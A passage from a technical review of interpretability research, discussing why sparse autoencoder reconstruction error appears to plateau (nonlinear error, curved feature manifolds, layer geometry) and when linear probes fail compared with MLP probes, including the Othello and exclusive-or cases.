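In the middle layers studied most closely, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the error stayed almost constant as width grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. If the trend continues, even an SAE that learned every missing feature would keep the nonlinear error. The floor fitted to the total error was higher than the nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would also remain. At four other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width. Few SAEs were available there, so the claim that the nonlinear part stays nearly constant is well supported at only two of the six layers.

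Engels and colleagues also found that wide SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. Chance differences between training runs would probably not produce this overlap, but a weakness in the shared training method could, so the finding does not settle whether something in the activations causes the errors.

To test whether the two parts differ in kind, they trained a new SAE on each, using the errors of a 16k SAE at layer 20 of the 9B model. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 0.59 of its variance unexplained, against 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If the linear error consisted mainly of ordinary features that the original SAE had no latents for, a new SAE should arguably have explained much more than 46% of it.

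Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved the network's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore affects those predictions, but it would do so whether it came from features the SAE missed or from mistakes in its reconstruction.

The first of two attempts to reduce the nonlinear error kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that searches for the active latents and their strengths for each activation. This cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor choices by the encoder are probably not the main cause of that part. The directions in the dictionary could still be wrong, because the search did not change them.

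The second approach used SAEs on the components that feed the layer: its attention output, its MLP output and the previous layer's residual stream. Their reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The reconstruction from the layer's own SAE predicted 50%, although Engels and colleagues warn that this is partly because the error is defined using that reconstruction. Still, if a linear correction of the SAE's output can remove half of the nonlinear error, linear methods may be able to account for much of that error.

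### Nonlinear error without nonlinear features

It is tempting to conclude that a constant nonlinear error reveals nonlinear features, but the appendix of the same paper gives a different account. It models an activation as

x = Σ w_i y_i + Dense(x)

The y_i are feature directions, the w_i are their strengths, few of which are nonzero at once, and Dense(x) is anything that a sparse sum cannot capture. Suppose the SAE learns the m most common features, but with slightly wrong directions ŷ_i and strengths ŵ_i. Its error then has three parts:

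e = Σ_{i > m} w_i y_i + Dense(x) + Σ_{i ≤ m} (w_i y_i − ŵ_i ŷ_i)

The first sum contains the missing features, and the last term is what Engels and colleagues call introduced error. If the missing features and the dense part occupy directions separate from the learned features, a linear map can recover both. Only the introduced error then counts as nonlinear, provided no linear map can predict it. Under this model, a constant nonlinear error would mostly measure the SAE's own mistakes.

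A threshold alone can cause such a mistake. Suppose a feature has one fixed direction and a strength of 0, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and its latent is zero for any strength below 2. The SAE makes an error of 1 when the strength is 1, and no error otherwise. The best linear prediction of this error from the strength explains only 1/28 of its variance, so more than 96% of it counts as nonlinear even though the feature itself is linear.

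Conversely, a feature that is not a single direction can appear only as linear error. Suppose one of the network's features is a position on a circle, and the circle lies in a plane that no other feature uses. An SAE with no latents in that plane would miss the feature completely, and its error would be the part of x in the plane, which is a linear function of x.

Engels and colleagues tested their model on activations with known contents. They took the reconstructions of one SAE as new activations, passed them through the same SAE again, hid some of its latents and added Gaussian noise. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the second reconstruction. These results are encouraging, but real introduced error may not behave like Gaussian noise.

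The method failed on sums of random vectors. The test used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at once, and left out some directions to imitate an SAE. Without noise, the variance left unexplained after the linear correction should have been zero throughout, but it rose and then fell as the number of omitted directions increased.

Overlap between features would explain that result. Let the missing features supply a fraction p of the variance, and suppose that the missing and learned features are independent and spread evenly over the same dimensions. The best linear estimate of the missing part is then px. Its squared error, as a share of the total variance, is

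(1 − p)² p + p² (1 − p) = p(1 − p)

The "nonlinear" error is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 1/2, which matches the observed shape, yet all of it comes from ordinary linear features in superposition. It also changes slowly with p. If a wider SAE lowers p from 0.35 to 0.25, the nonlinear error falls only from 0.23 to 0.19. This slow change could explain some of the near-constancy in real SAEs.

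The overlap is probably less complete in real activations than in this example, where the linear map explains a fraction p of the error's variance. For the 16k SAE at layer 20, the map explained about half of the error's variance. If the overlap were as complete as in the example, that SAE would have to leave half of the activation's variance unexplained.

Engels and colleagues suspect that random vectors are too unlike real activations. Activations built from SAE latents are also imperfect substitutes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that small changes to real activations have little effect on later layers, but their synthetic activations lacked this stability. The successful test may therefore overstate how well the method works.

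A later study supports part of the original interpretation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applies the same split to the errors of SAEs trained only on clinical text, using activations from Gemma 2 9B. These errors were smaller than those of Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share was nonlinear, as expected if a narrower subject lets an SAE learn more of the features it would otherwise miss. The result does not show what the nonlinear remainder contains, and error introduced by the SAE is still at least as plausible an explanation as nonlinear features.

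### Whether SAE errors do unusual damage

How much the errors harm the network may be another clue. In an early experiment on GPT-2 small, replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. Some researchers called the errors pathological because they seemed to affect the network where it was most sensitive. This raised the worry that SAEs with low reconstruction error might still miss what the network relies on. The result also matters for circuit analysis, where researchers often include SAE errors as unexplained error nodes.

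A completely random direction is a weak baseline, because an SAE error of the same length can increase KL divergence much more without anything being unusual about the SAE. Suppose a network responds to only 100 of its 768 dimensions. A random error has about 13% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE error confined to them has all of it there. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the length, so the SAE error would increase it nearly eight times as much.

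Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with two fairer comparisons. One moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, and the other moved it along the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Both comparisons avoided directions that subtract the original activation, because these do extra damage.

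Completely random directions again did far less damage than the SAE errors. Most of the gap disappeared with the new comparisons, and at layer 6 the SAE errors did about as much damage as the covariance-matched perturbations. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

This result removes most of the reason to think SAE errors are unusually harmful, at least in GPT-2 small. It is also evidence against the idea that SAEs discard only noise in directions the network ignores, since such errors would do little damage. Missing linear features, nonlinear features and introduced error could all harm the network about this much, so we can't tell from the damage which of them makes up the floor.

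## Curved and multi-dimensional features as a cause of the floor

A common explanation for the floor is that some features span several dimensions instead of a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week on one circle and the months on another. Anthropic's more recent *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes a curved feature that a model uses to track the length of the current line of text. Researchers call these feature manifolds because their values lie on a curve or surface instead of a straight line. An SAE can only describe them using fixed directions, so it may need several latents, or even thousands, for one feature.

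A circle in a plot of activations doesn't prove that the network uses the circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B gradually from the average position for one value, such as Wednesday, to the average for the next, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) removed the part of an activation in Mistral-7B that lay in a learned subspace for months, and the total probability of month names fell from 86% to 41%. In prompts where month names were unlikely, adding a vector in that subspace raised their probability from 6% to 79%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The networks clearly use these subspaces. The evidence that they use the circular shape is weaker,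 because the probabilities would also change smoothly between two neighbouring days if each day had its own direction.

### What a manifold costs an SAE

A manifold can use up an SAE's active latents. An ordinary feature needs only one active latent. Two can reconstruct a circle exactly, as shown earlier, but some curves need more. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied how InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, represents the orientation of curved lines. As the orientation turns through 360°, the activation circles once in one plane, twice in another and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the feature's variance. Although a single angle determines the feature's value, an SAE with a fixed set of directions would need six active latents to capture the 89% of the variance in these planes.

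An SAE can instead cover the manifold with many directions and activate only one or two at a time, as in the earlier circle calculation. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a bound on this approach. Suppose a feature's values have length t and fill a patch of a sphere in d dimensions, and the SAE may use k active latents, with k below d. To keep the largest error below ε, the number of directions must grow at least as fast as

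(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For d = 6 and k = 2, halving the permitted error quadruples this bound. With k = 6, six directions are enough for zero error. The bound stays finite for every positive ε, so it gives no reason to expect a true floor.

Bhalla and colleagues found that trained SAEs mix the two approaches, with redundant latents active at each point and each latent covering only part of the manifold. They call this dilution. Such an SAE can have low error even though no small group of its latents corresponds to the feature.

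### How latents pile up on common features

An SAE has to divide its latents among many features, some far more common than others. Michaud and colleagues model this division by assuming that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features:

loss = Σ_i p_i L_i(n_i), where Σ_i n_i = N

Here p_i is the frequency of feature i, n_i is the number of latents that represent it, L_i is the loss on that feature when it occurs, and N is the SAE's width.

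If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for each. The best SAE gives a latent to each of the N most common features, and widening it always adds new ones. On a manifold, though, extra latents can keep reducing the loss. Suppose that frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as n_i^(−β). At the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes, because otherwise moving a latent would help. This gives

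β p_i n_i^(−β−1) = constant

n_i ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, then γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. The most common feature therefore keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that share is about a third. A feature gets a latent only if its n_i is at least about 1, so the number of features found grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), or N^0.7 in this example. An SAE with 100 times as many latents finds only 25 times as many features. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

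The loss falls as N^(−β) when β is the smaller exponent and as N^(−α) when α is smaller. Both are power laws without a floor, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether latents are piling up. But with β = 0.05, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 3%, which would be easy to mistake for a plateau.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents, where the most common feature was a manifold and all other features were either on or off, with α = 0.5. The SAE found only 3 million features, which left about 97 million latents on the manifold. A calculation with β = 0.05 gives almost the same answer. The 97-millionth latent on the manifold lowers its loss by about 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or 2 × 10^(−10). The three-millionth feature is (3 million)^1.5, or about 5 billion, times rarer than the manifold, so giving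 it a latent lowers the loss by about the same amount.

### Whether real SAEs do this

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open. They think the strongest argument against a pile-up is probably the early plateau described above, which occurred at about two latents per dimension on synthetic points that varied in their distance from the centre. Activation strengths also vary in real networks, so this may be the more realistic case. If so, manifolds would not use up the SAE's width, but each would still need several active latents.

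However, the plateau may depend on the type of SAE. Suppose a latent reads along one direction and activates when its reading exceeds 0.9. On a circle of radius 1, it is active within 26° of that direction. At radius 2 it is active within 63°, and at radius 0.5 it is never active. A fixed threshold therefore can't restrict a latent to a narrow arc when the radius varies. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which learn a threshold for each latent), and both have this limitation. SAEs that keep the k largest readings, like the one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, select latents by relative size, so rescaling an activation need not change which latents are active. These SAEs might still be able to cover a manifold piece by piece when the radius varies.

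A sparsity penalty also rewards adding directions that aren't needed for reconstruction. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular latents can be reconstructed exactly by activating each at 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at the point would also reconstruct it exactly with an activation of only 1, which makes the penalty 29% smaller. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under a penalty of this kind, adding any such in-between direction lowers the best achievable loss on a spherical feature.

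Estimates of α and β for real networks are too rough to show whether latents pile up. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of the latents falls with their rank as a power of −0.74 or −0.57. Michaud and colleagues read this as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their definition, though, the power is −(1 + α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative α is below any positive β, so latents would not pile up. But covering a manifold would also flatten the frequency curve, by splitting one common feature among many rarer latents, so this measurement can't settle the question. For β, they use an exponent of about 0.05 that they measured on synthetic spheres.

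If many latents pile up on a manifold with few dimensions, such as a curve, neighbouring latents should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found few latents this close together in SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead and so did not cover any part of a manifold. This is good evidence against a pile-up on manifolds with few dimensions. On a 20-dimensional surface, even a large number of latents would stay far apart, so this test would not detect a pile-up there.

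### Geometry and scaling across 68 layers

If the shape of the activations limits SAEs, error should fall more slowly with width at layers where the shape is more complicated. Zaher and colleagues tested this on the 844 Gemma Scope SAEs described earlier. For every layer they estimated a width exponent at an L0 of 50, assuming a floor of zero, and computed four measures of shape from 50,000 activations:

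- intrinsic dimension, the number of local degrees of freedom
- multi-scale curvature, the extra variance that escapes a flat approximation when it has to cover 200 neighbouring activations instead of 30
- tangent variation, how far the best flat approximation rotates between nearby activations
- heterogeneity, how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

They then compared nested hypotheses. In the simplest, the exponent is the same at every layer, as one assumes when extending a law fitted at a single layer to the whole network. In the others, it depends on one measure, the two least correlated measures, or all four. The table gives the share of variance each hypothesis explained when predicting a layer left out of the fit. A negative value means the prediction was worse than using the overall average.

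| Exponent depends on | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same at every layer) | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The two least correlated measures | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All four measures | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The exponent varies between layers, and curvature alone predicts it about as well as any combination of predictors. A regression on curvature fitted to the 2B model explained 92% of the variance in the 9B model. Both models belong to the same family, so this result doesn't establish a general law.

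Shape changes gradually with depth, and so do many other properties of a network. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, dropped the layers next to each block from the fit, and compared shape with curves based on depth alone. The best depth curve scored −0.29 on the 2B model and 0.18 on the 9B model, while intrinsic dimension and curvature together scored 0.83 and 0.96. The depth curves were at a disadvantage, because polynomials and splines often extrapolate badly. A flexible depth curve fitted to all the layers left only about 1% of the variance unexplained, and shape could not predict that remainder on held-out layers. Shape is a better predictor than depth, but another property measured layer by layer, such as how quickly variance falls off across linear directions, might do equally well.

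The curvature measure may also count high-dimensional noise as curvature. Thirty neighbours can differ in at most 30 directions, so a 20-dimensional flat approximation captures most of their scatter even if it is random. Two hundred neighbours can scatter in up to 200 directions, and the same approximation misses much more of that variance. The strong correlation is therefore consistent both with curved features and with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that activations contain an unstructured part.

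The evidence about floors is much more limited, because it comes from only three layers in each model. In both models, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors, a pattern that random ordering would produce one time in 36. When the fit included a floor, the exponent was nearly constant across the three layers of the 2B model, at 0.38 to 0.40. Without a floor, it fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Curvature may therefore predict the slope mainly because a higher floor makes the curve look flatter.

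Uneven training complicates this result. The SAEs with 16,000 latents or fewer were trained on 4 billion tokens, and those with 1 million latents on 16 billion. By the rule that Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, the widest SAEs would have needed about 60 billion tokens to converge equally well. Undertraining the widest SAEs raises the fitted floor. If SAEs also converge more slowly at layers with a more complicated shape, undertraining alone could produce the observed order.

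### Separating dimension from curvature

In Gemma, layers with a high intrinsic dimension also tend to have high curvature. To vary the two separately, Zaher and colleagues used the 150 synthetic surfaces mentioned earlier, which sit in a 128-dimensional space. Each surface began as a flat sheet of 4 to 16 dimensions. They left 13 flat and bent the rest by adding a term of adjustable strength. They trained SAEs with 32 active latents on every surface, using the same stopping rule at all five widths.

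The main analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. On the flat sheets the error was below 0.00002, as expected, because 32 active latents can span a flat sheet of 16 dimensions.

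The experiment rules out uneven training budgets as the cause of these differences. But the bending term also spreads the surface over more of the space. On a ten-dimensional sheet with the strongest bending, roughly three-quarters of the variance lies outside the original ten dimensions, spread across the other 118. Thirty-two active latents would reconstruct such widely spread variance poorly even if the surface were flat, so the result might reflect the number of directions a surface occupies as much as its curvature.

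Zaher and colleagues call the residual "irreducible" in a conference abstract, but in the main text of the revised paper they do not claim that it is irreducible at infinite width.

### Dictionaries built for manifolds

If SAEs stall because they describe each curve one direction at a time, a dictionary whose basic unit can represent a whole curve might do better. A block-sparse dictionary groups its directions into blocks of, say, three. For each input it selects a few blocks and uses every direction in them, with positive or negative coordinates, so one block can represent a whole circle.

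Whether this should lower the error depends on how we measure sparsity. Suppose we count active coordinates, so that 20 active blocks of six directions count the same as 120 active latents. An ordinary SAE that contains the same directions and their negatives can then reproduce any reconstruction the block-sparse dictionary makes, with no more active latents. The best block-sparse dictionary therefore cannot have lower error than the best ordinary SAE of twice its width, if the active directions are chosen optimally in both. The block-sparse dictionary can still be easier to train or interpret.

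Dalili and Mahdavi made this comparison on GPT-2 small, giving every dictionary 24,576 directions, about 120 active coordinates and 300 million training tokens. The block-sparse dictionary recovered 98.7% of the prediction quality lost by zeroing the activations, while ordinary SAEs recovered 99.6% or 99.7%, so the block-sparse one left three to four times as much unrecovered. A Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, also reached 99.6%, no better than an ordinary SAE. The block-sparse dictionary did organise related values better. A linear classifier using at most six of its coordinates could identify which member of a family was present (such as which weekday) with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE.

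Fel and colleagues report that larger blocks reduce reconstruction error on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They held the number of active blocks fixed, so a dictionary with blocks of three used three times as many active coordinates as the SAE. The advantage also shrank as the dictionaries widened, so it is weak evidence about a floor. A second comparison accounts for the extra coordinates by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation with 20% of its variance unexplained. Blocks of two to four directions needed fewer bits than single directions at every width tested. Blocks therefore describe these activations more compactly, but this comparison doesn't measure where the error would level off.

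Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, but the average block used only two to four, so they conclude that features in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional on average. However, in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) sometimes found up to three separate linear features merged into one block on synthetic data, so some of the apparent dimensions in DINOv3 could come from such mergers.

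Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, change the latents so that each computes a quadratic function of the activation, such as x₁² + x₂², which is constant around a circle. Using an earlier version of the method, Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, found a circle for the first digits of a year by inspecting the autoencoder's weights alone. They offer these models as a way to discover manifolds, which is a different aim from lowering reconstruction error at a fixed budget.

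Even when a dictionary has a suitable form, training may not find the manifolds. Jerpelea and Ananthram built a dataset of 64 straight and 64 curved features, with four present in each sample, and gave their block-sparse dictionary the right number of active blocks and enough dimensions in each. The best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for the best-matching latent of an SAE with as many parameters. Some curved features still split across two blocks, and which ones split changed with the random seed. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs, so training caused the splitting, not the dictionary's form. A new rule for choosing between overlapping blocks raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. On real image models, they used the original rule, and most features were still spread over several blocks.

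## Linear probes that stop improving

Unlike an SAE, a linear probe has no width to increase, so a plateau here means that its error stays high at every layer of the network, even with more training data. If a small MLP probe then does much better on the same activations, the network may still have a linear code for a slightly different property. This happened in the best-known case, a network trained on the board game Othello, which was at first wrongly thought to represent the original property nonlinearly.

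### Exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network stores the bits a and b along separate directions f and g, so that x = af + bg. A linear probe can only compute a score αa + βb + c and answer "yes" when the score is positive. To read the exclusive-or, it would need

c < 0, α + c > 0, β + c > 0 and α + β + c < 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives α + β + c > −c. Since c is negative, the left side must be positive, which contradicts the last condition. The best linear probe is right on three of the four combinations, so its accuracy is 75% if the combinations are equally common. A linear probe can compute "and" and "or" because a threshold on a + b is enough for either.

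The exclusive-or becomes linearly readable once the network has a neuron that fires only when both bits are 1, such as ReLU(a + b − 1), because

a XOR b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

A linear probe can therefore fail at one layer and succeed at the next. But its success doesn't show that the network uses the exclusive-or, since the network may use only the "and".

This may happen often. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) discusses evidence that language models have linear readouts for the exclusive-or of seemingly arbitrary features. N features have about 2^N such combinations, far too many for a network to have a dedicated computation for each, so one explanation is that most arise "by accident". *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which both a single bit and an exclusive-or are linearly readable. The weights for reading the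 exclusive-or are about 2.4 times as large overall, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would tend to learn the single bit when both fit its training data.

An MLP probe can compute the exclusive-or of two features, a and b, with its own hidden neurons. When it recovers the exclusive-or and a linear probe cannot, we learn that the activations contain a and b, but not that the network ever combined them.

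### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of moves. Its input never included the board itself, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network tracked the state of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

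The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would be wrong on about 23.5%. The linear probes had evidently learned very little about colour. MLP probes with one hidden layer reached an error of 1.7%. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, whose activations still carry some information about the moves, the MLP probes' error stayed above 25%. This is good evidence that the MLP probes weren't computing the board themselves from information about the moves.

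Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the board state that the MLP probes decode. They adjusted the network's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

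*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network and changed only the labels. It labeled a disc "mine" if the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" otherwise. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers in the paper's comparison.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
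| MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The original colour labels were an exclusive-or of whose disc it was and whose turn it was. Let m be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when mt = +1 and white when mt = −1. If the network codes m and t separately, a linear probe for colour must predict their product, and as in the earlier example, no linear function can do that when both factors average zero. The MLP probe only had to multiply m by t. More data would therefore not have removed the plateau, which came from the choice of target variable.

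Training a linear probe only on black's turns could have revealed this. The probe would have succeeded, because "black" and "mine" are the same label on those turns. Whenever an MLP probe does much better than a linear one, an easy test is to split the data by some variable that might interact with the target and fit a separate linear probe to each part.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the code is linear by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations. This left 0.10 errors on average, slightly fewer than the gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network computes the relative labels. The earlier intervention had shown that the network uses the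 board, but not the form of the code, because an edit guided by a nonlinear probe can also work on a linear code.

They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network and give the example of a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of a distance. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description fits Newton's law better. Similarly, the angle around a circular feature is not a linear function of the activations, although its sine and cosine are. When a linear probe stalls, we can therefore conclude that its target is not linear in these activations, which is a weaker claim than that the network's code is nonlinear.

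Later work mostly supports the linear reading. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares linear probes on the network's activations with linear probes on a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. Adding the activations to this record did not improve accuracy for black and white, but it added 18 percentage points for mine and theirs, so the relative code contains the results of flips that the record lacks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the two directions that a linear probe used for each square and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which suggests there is no second linear copy of the board, though a nonlinear copy could still exist. (Always guessing "empty" would score higher than 33% on ordinary positions, so the figure may give the three classes equal weight.) *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across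 Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions for the 64 squares combine a code for squares with a code for colours, and so are not independent. A set of separate linear probes can therefore reach almost perfect accuracy and still miss some of the structure.

Some recent studies still treat the gap between MLP and linear probes as evidence about form. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) calls it the "probe gap" and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. In Othello, however, the gap for black and white was about 24 percentage points even though the board had a linear code. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a language model starts its answer, whether it will succeed. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, an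 MLP probe scored 0.76 and a linear probe 0.64. The study suggests that reasoning moves the signal into a nonlinear subspace. Alternatively, success may depend on a combination of two linearly coded properties, such as a problem's difficulty and type.

MLP probes can also do no better than linear ones. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared the two at 19 layers of four audio-language models and found that the MLP probes were worse by one percentage point on average. It infers that the linear probes were close to the limit of what can be decoded from those layers. Both kinds of probe would also stall together if the label depended on information missing from the activations, as discussed earlier, but they can fail together even when all the information is present.

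### A code that uses magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report such a case in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and store all information about earlier tokens in a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. A network with a 64-unit state repeated 97% of sequences exactly.

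A linear code for this task would give each position its own subspace, which means distinguishing 30 tokens in nine places, or 270 combinations, within 64 dimensions. The small networks used the same direction for a token wherever it occurred, and coded its position by the size of its contribution. Suppose each contribution is 0.4 times the previous one. The sequence "c, a, c" then gives the state

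h = 1.00 E(c) + 0.40 E(a) + 0.16 E(c)

where E(c) is the direction for token c. The first token dominates, because all later contributions together can never exceed 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67. The network outputs c, subtracts 1.00 E(c), and finds that a is now the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next. No fixed direction isolates the second token, since the direction for c carries a total of 1.16 from two positions.

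They compared linear and MLP probes with one built to peel off the layers. They also tested interventions that change one part of a stored sequence and leave the rest alone. The linear interventions search for a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The magnitude intervention replaces an old token at position j with a new one by computing

h′ = h + s_j (E(new) − E(old))

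where the scale s_j is a learned function of position, with an exponential part. It succeeds if the GRU then repeats the changed sequence.

| Method | 64 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1% | 89% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 98% | 100% |
| Peeling probe | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear intervention, single positions | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| Linear intervention, neighbouring pairs | 1% | 97% | 100% |
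| Magnitude intervention | 87% | 91% | 94% |

For the 64-unit networks, these results are strong evidence that the linear form is wrong. In the interventions, the GRU's own decoder has to use the edited state, so a probe that had only learned the task itself could not produce the 87% accuracy. When Csordás and colleagues fixed parts of the scaling rule instead of learning them, accuracy fell to 21%.

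The linear methods can find a linear code in a state of only 64 units when there is one. This was tested with GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks could not peel off tokens in the same way and learned a linear code. With 64 units, a linear probe reached 89%, and the linear intervention on neighbouring pairs reached 95%.

The magnitude intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone does not show that a network stores positions by magnitude. The linear interventions must also fail on the same network. The evidence is limited to small recurrent networks on a memory task, and Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn magnitude codes.

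Both standard probes failed on a state from which the network itself could repeat almost every sequence, and the MLP probe reached only 4% accuracy. The failure of several probes is therefore weak evidence that information is absent if all of them are designed to read the whole answer in one step. This qualifies the argument in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, that the failure of every attempted probe is strong though defeasible evidence of absence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a related result in language models. For some tasks, adding a vector to the activations made the model give the right answer in 46% to 90% of cases, yet none of three decoders, including an MLP probe, could recover the answer from the activations.

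### Probes that learn the task themselves

A more powerful probe could reach high accuracy on a property the network doesn't compute. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can itself learn to compute almost any property of that input.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

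A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's 0.1-point gain on the real tags is weak evidence of a nonlinear code, because the same probe could memorise most of the random tags. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to regularise probes, did not improve selectivity.

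Accuracy also doesn't tell us how hard a probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online code, the sender and receiver

1. agree on a type of probe and a training method
2. send the first small block of labels without using a probe
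3. train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and use them to compress the next block
4. repeat step 3 with ever larger blocks until all the labels are sent.

With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total cost in bits is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier labels)

where the sum covers all later examples. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a short code. One that has to memorise each word gives a long code, even if it eventually becomes accurate. Another version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly.

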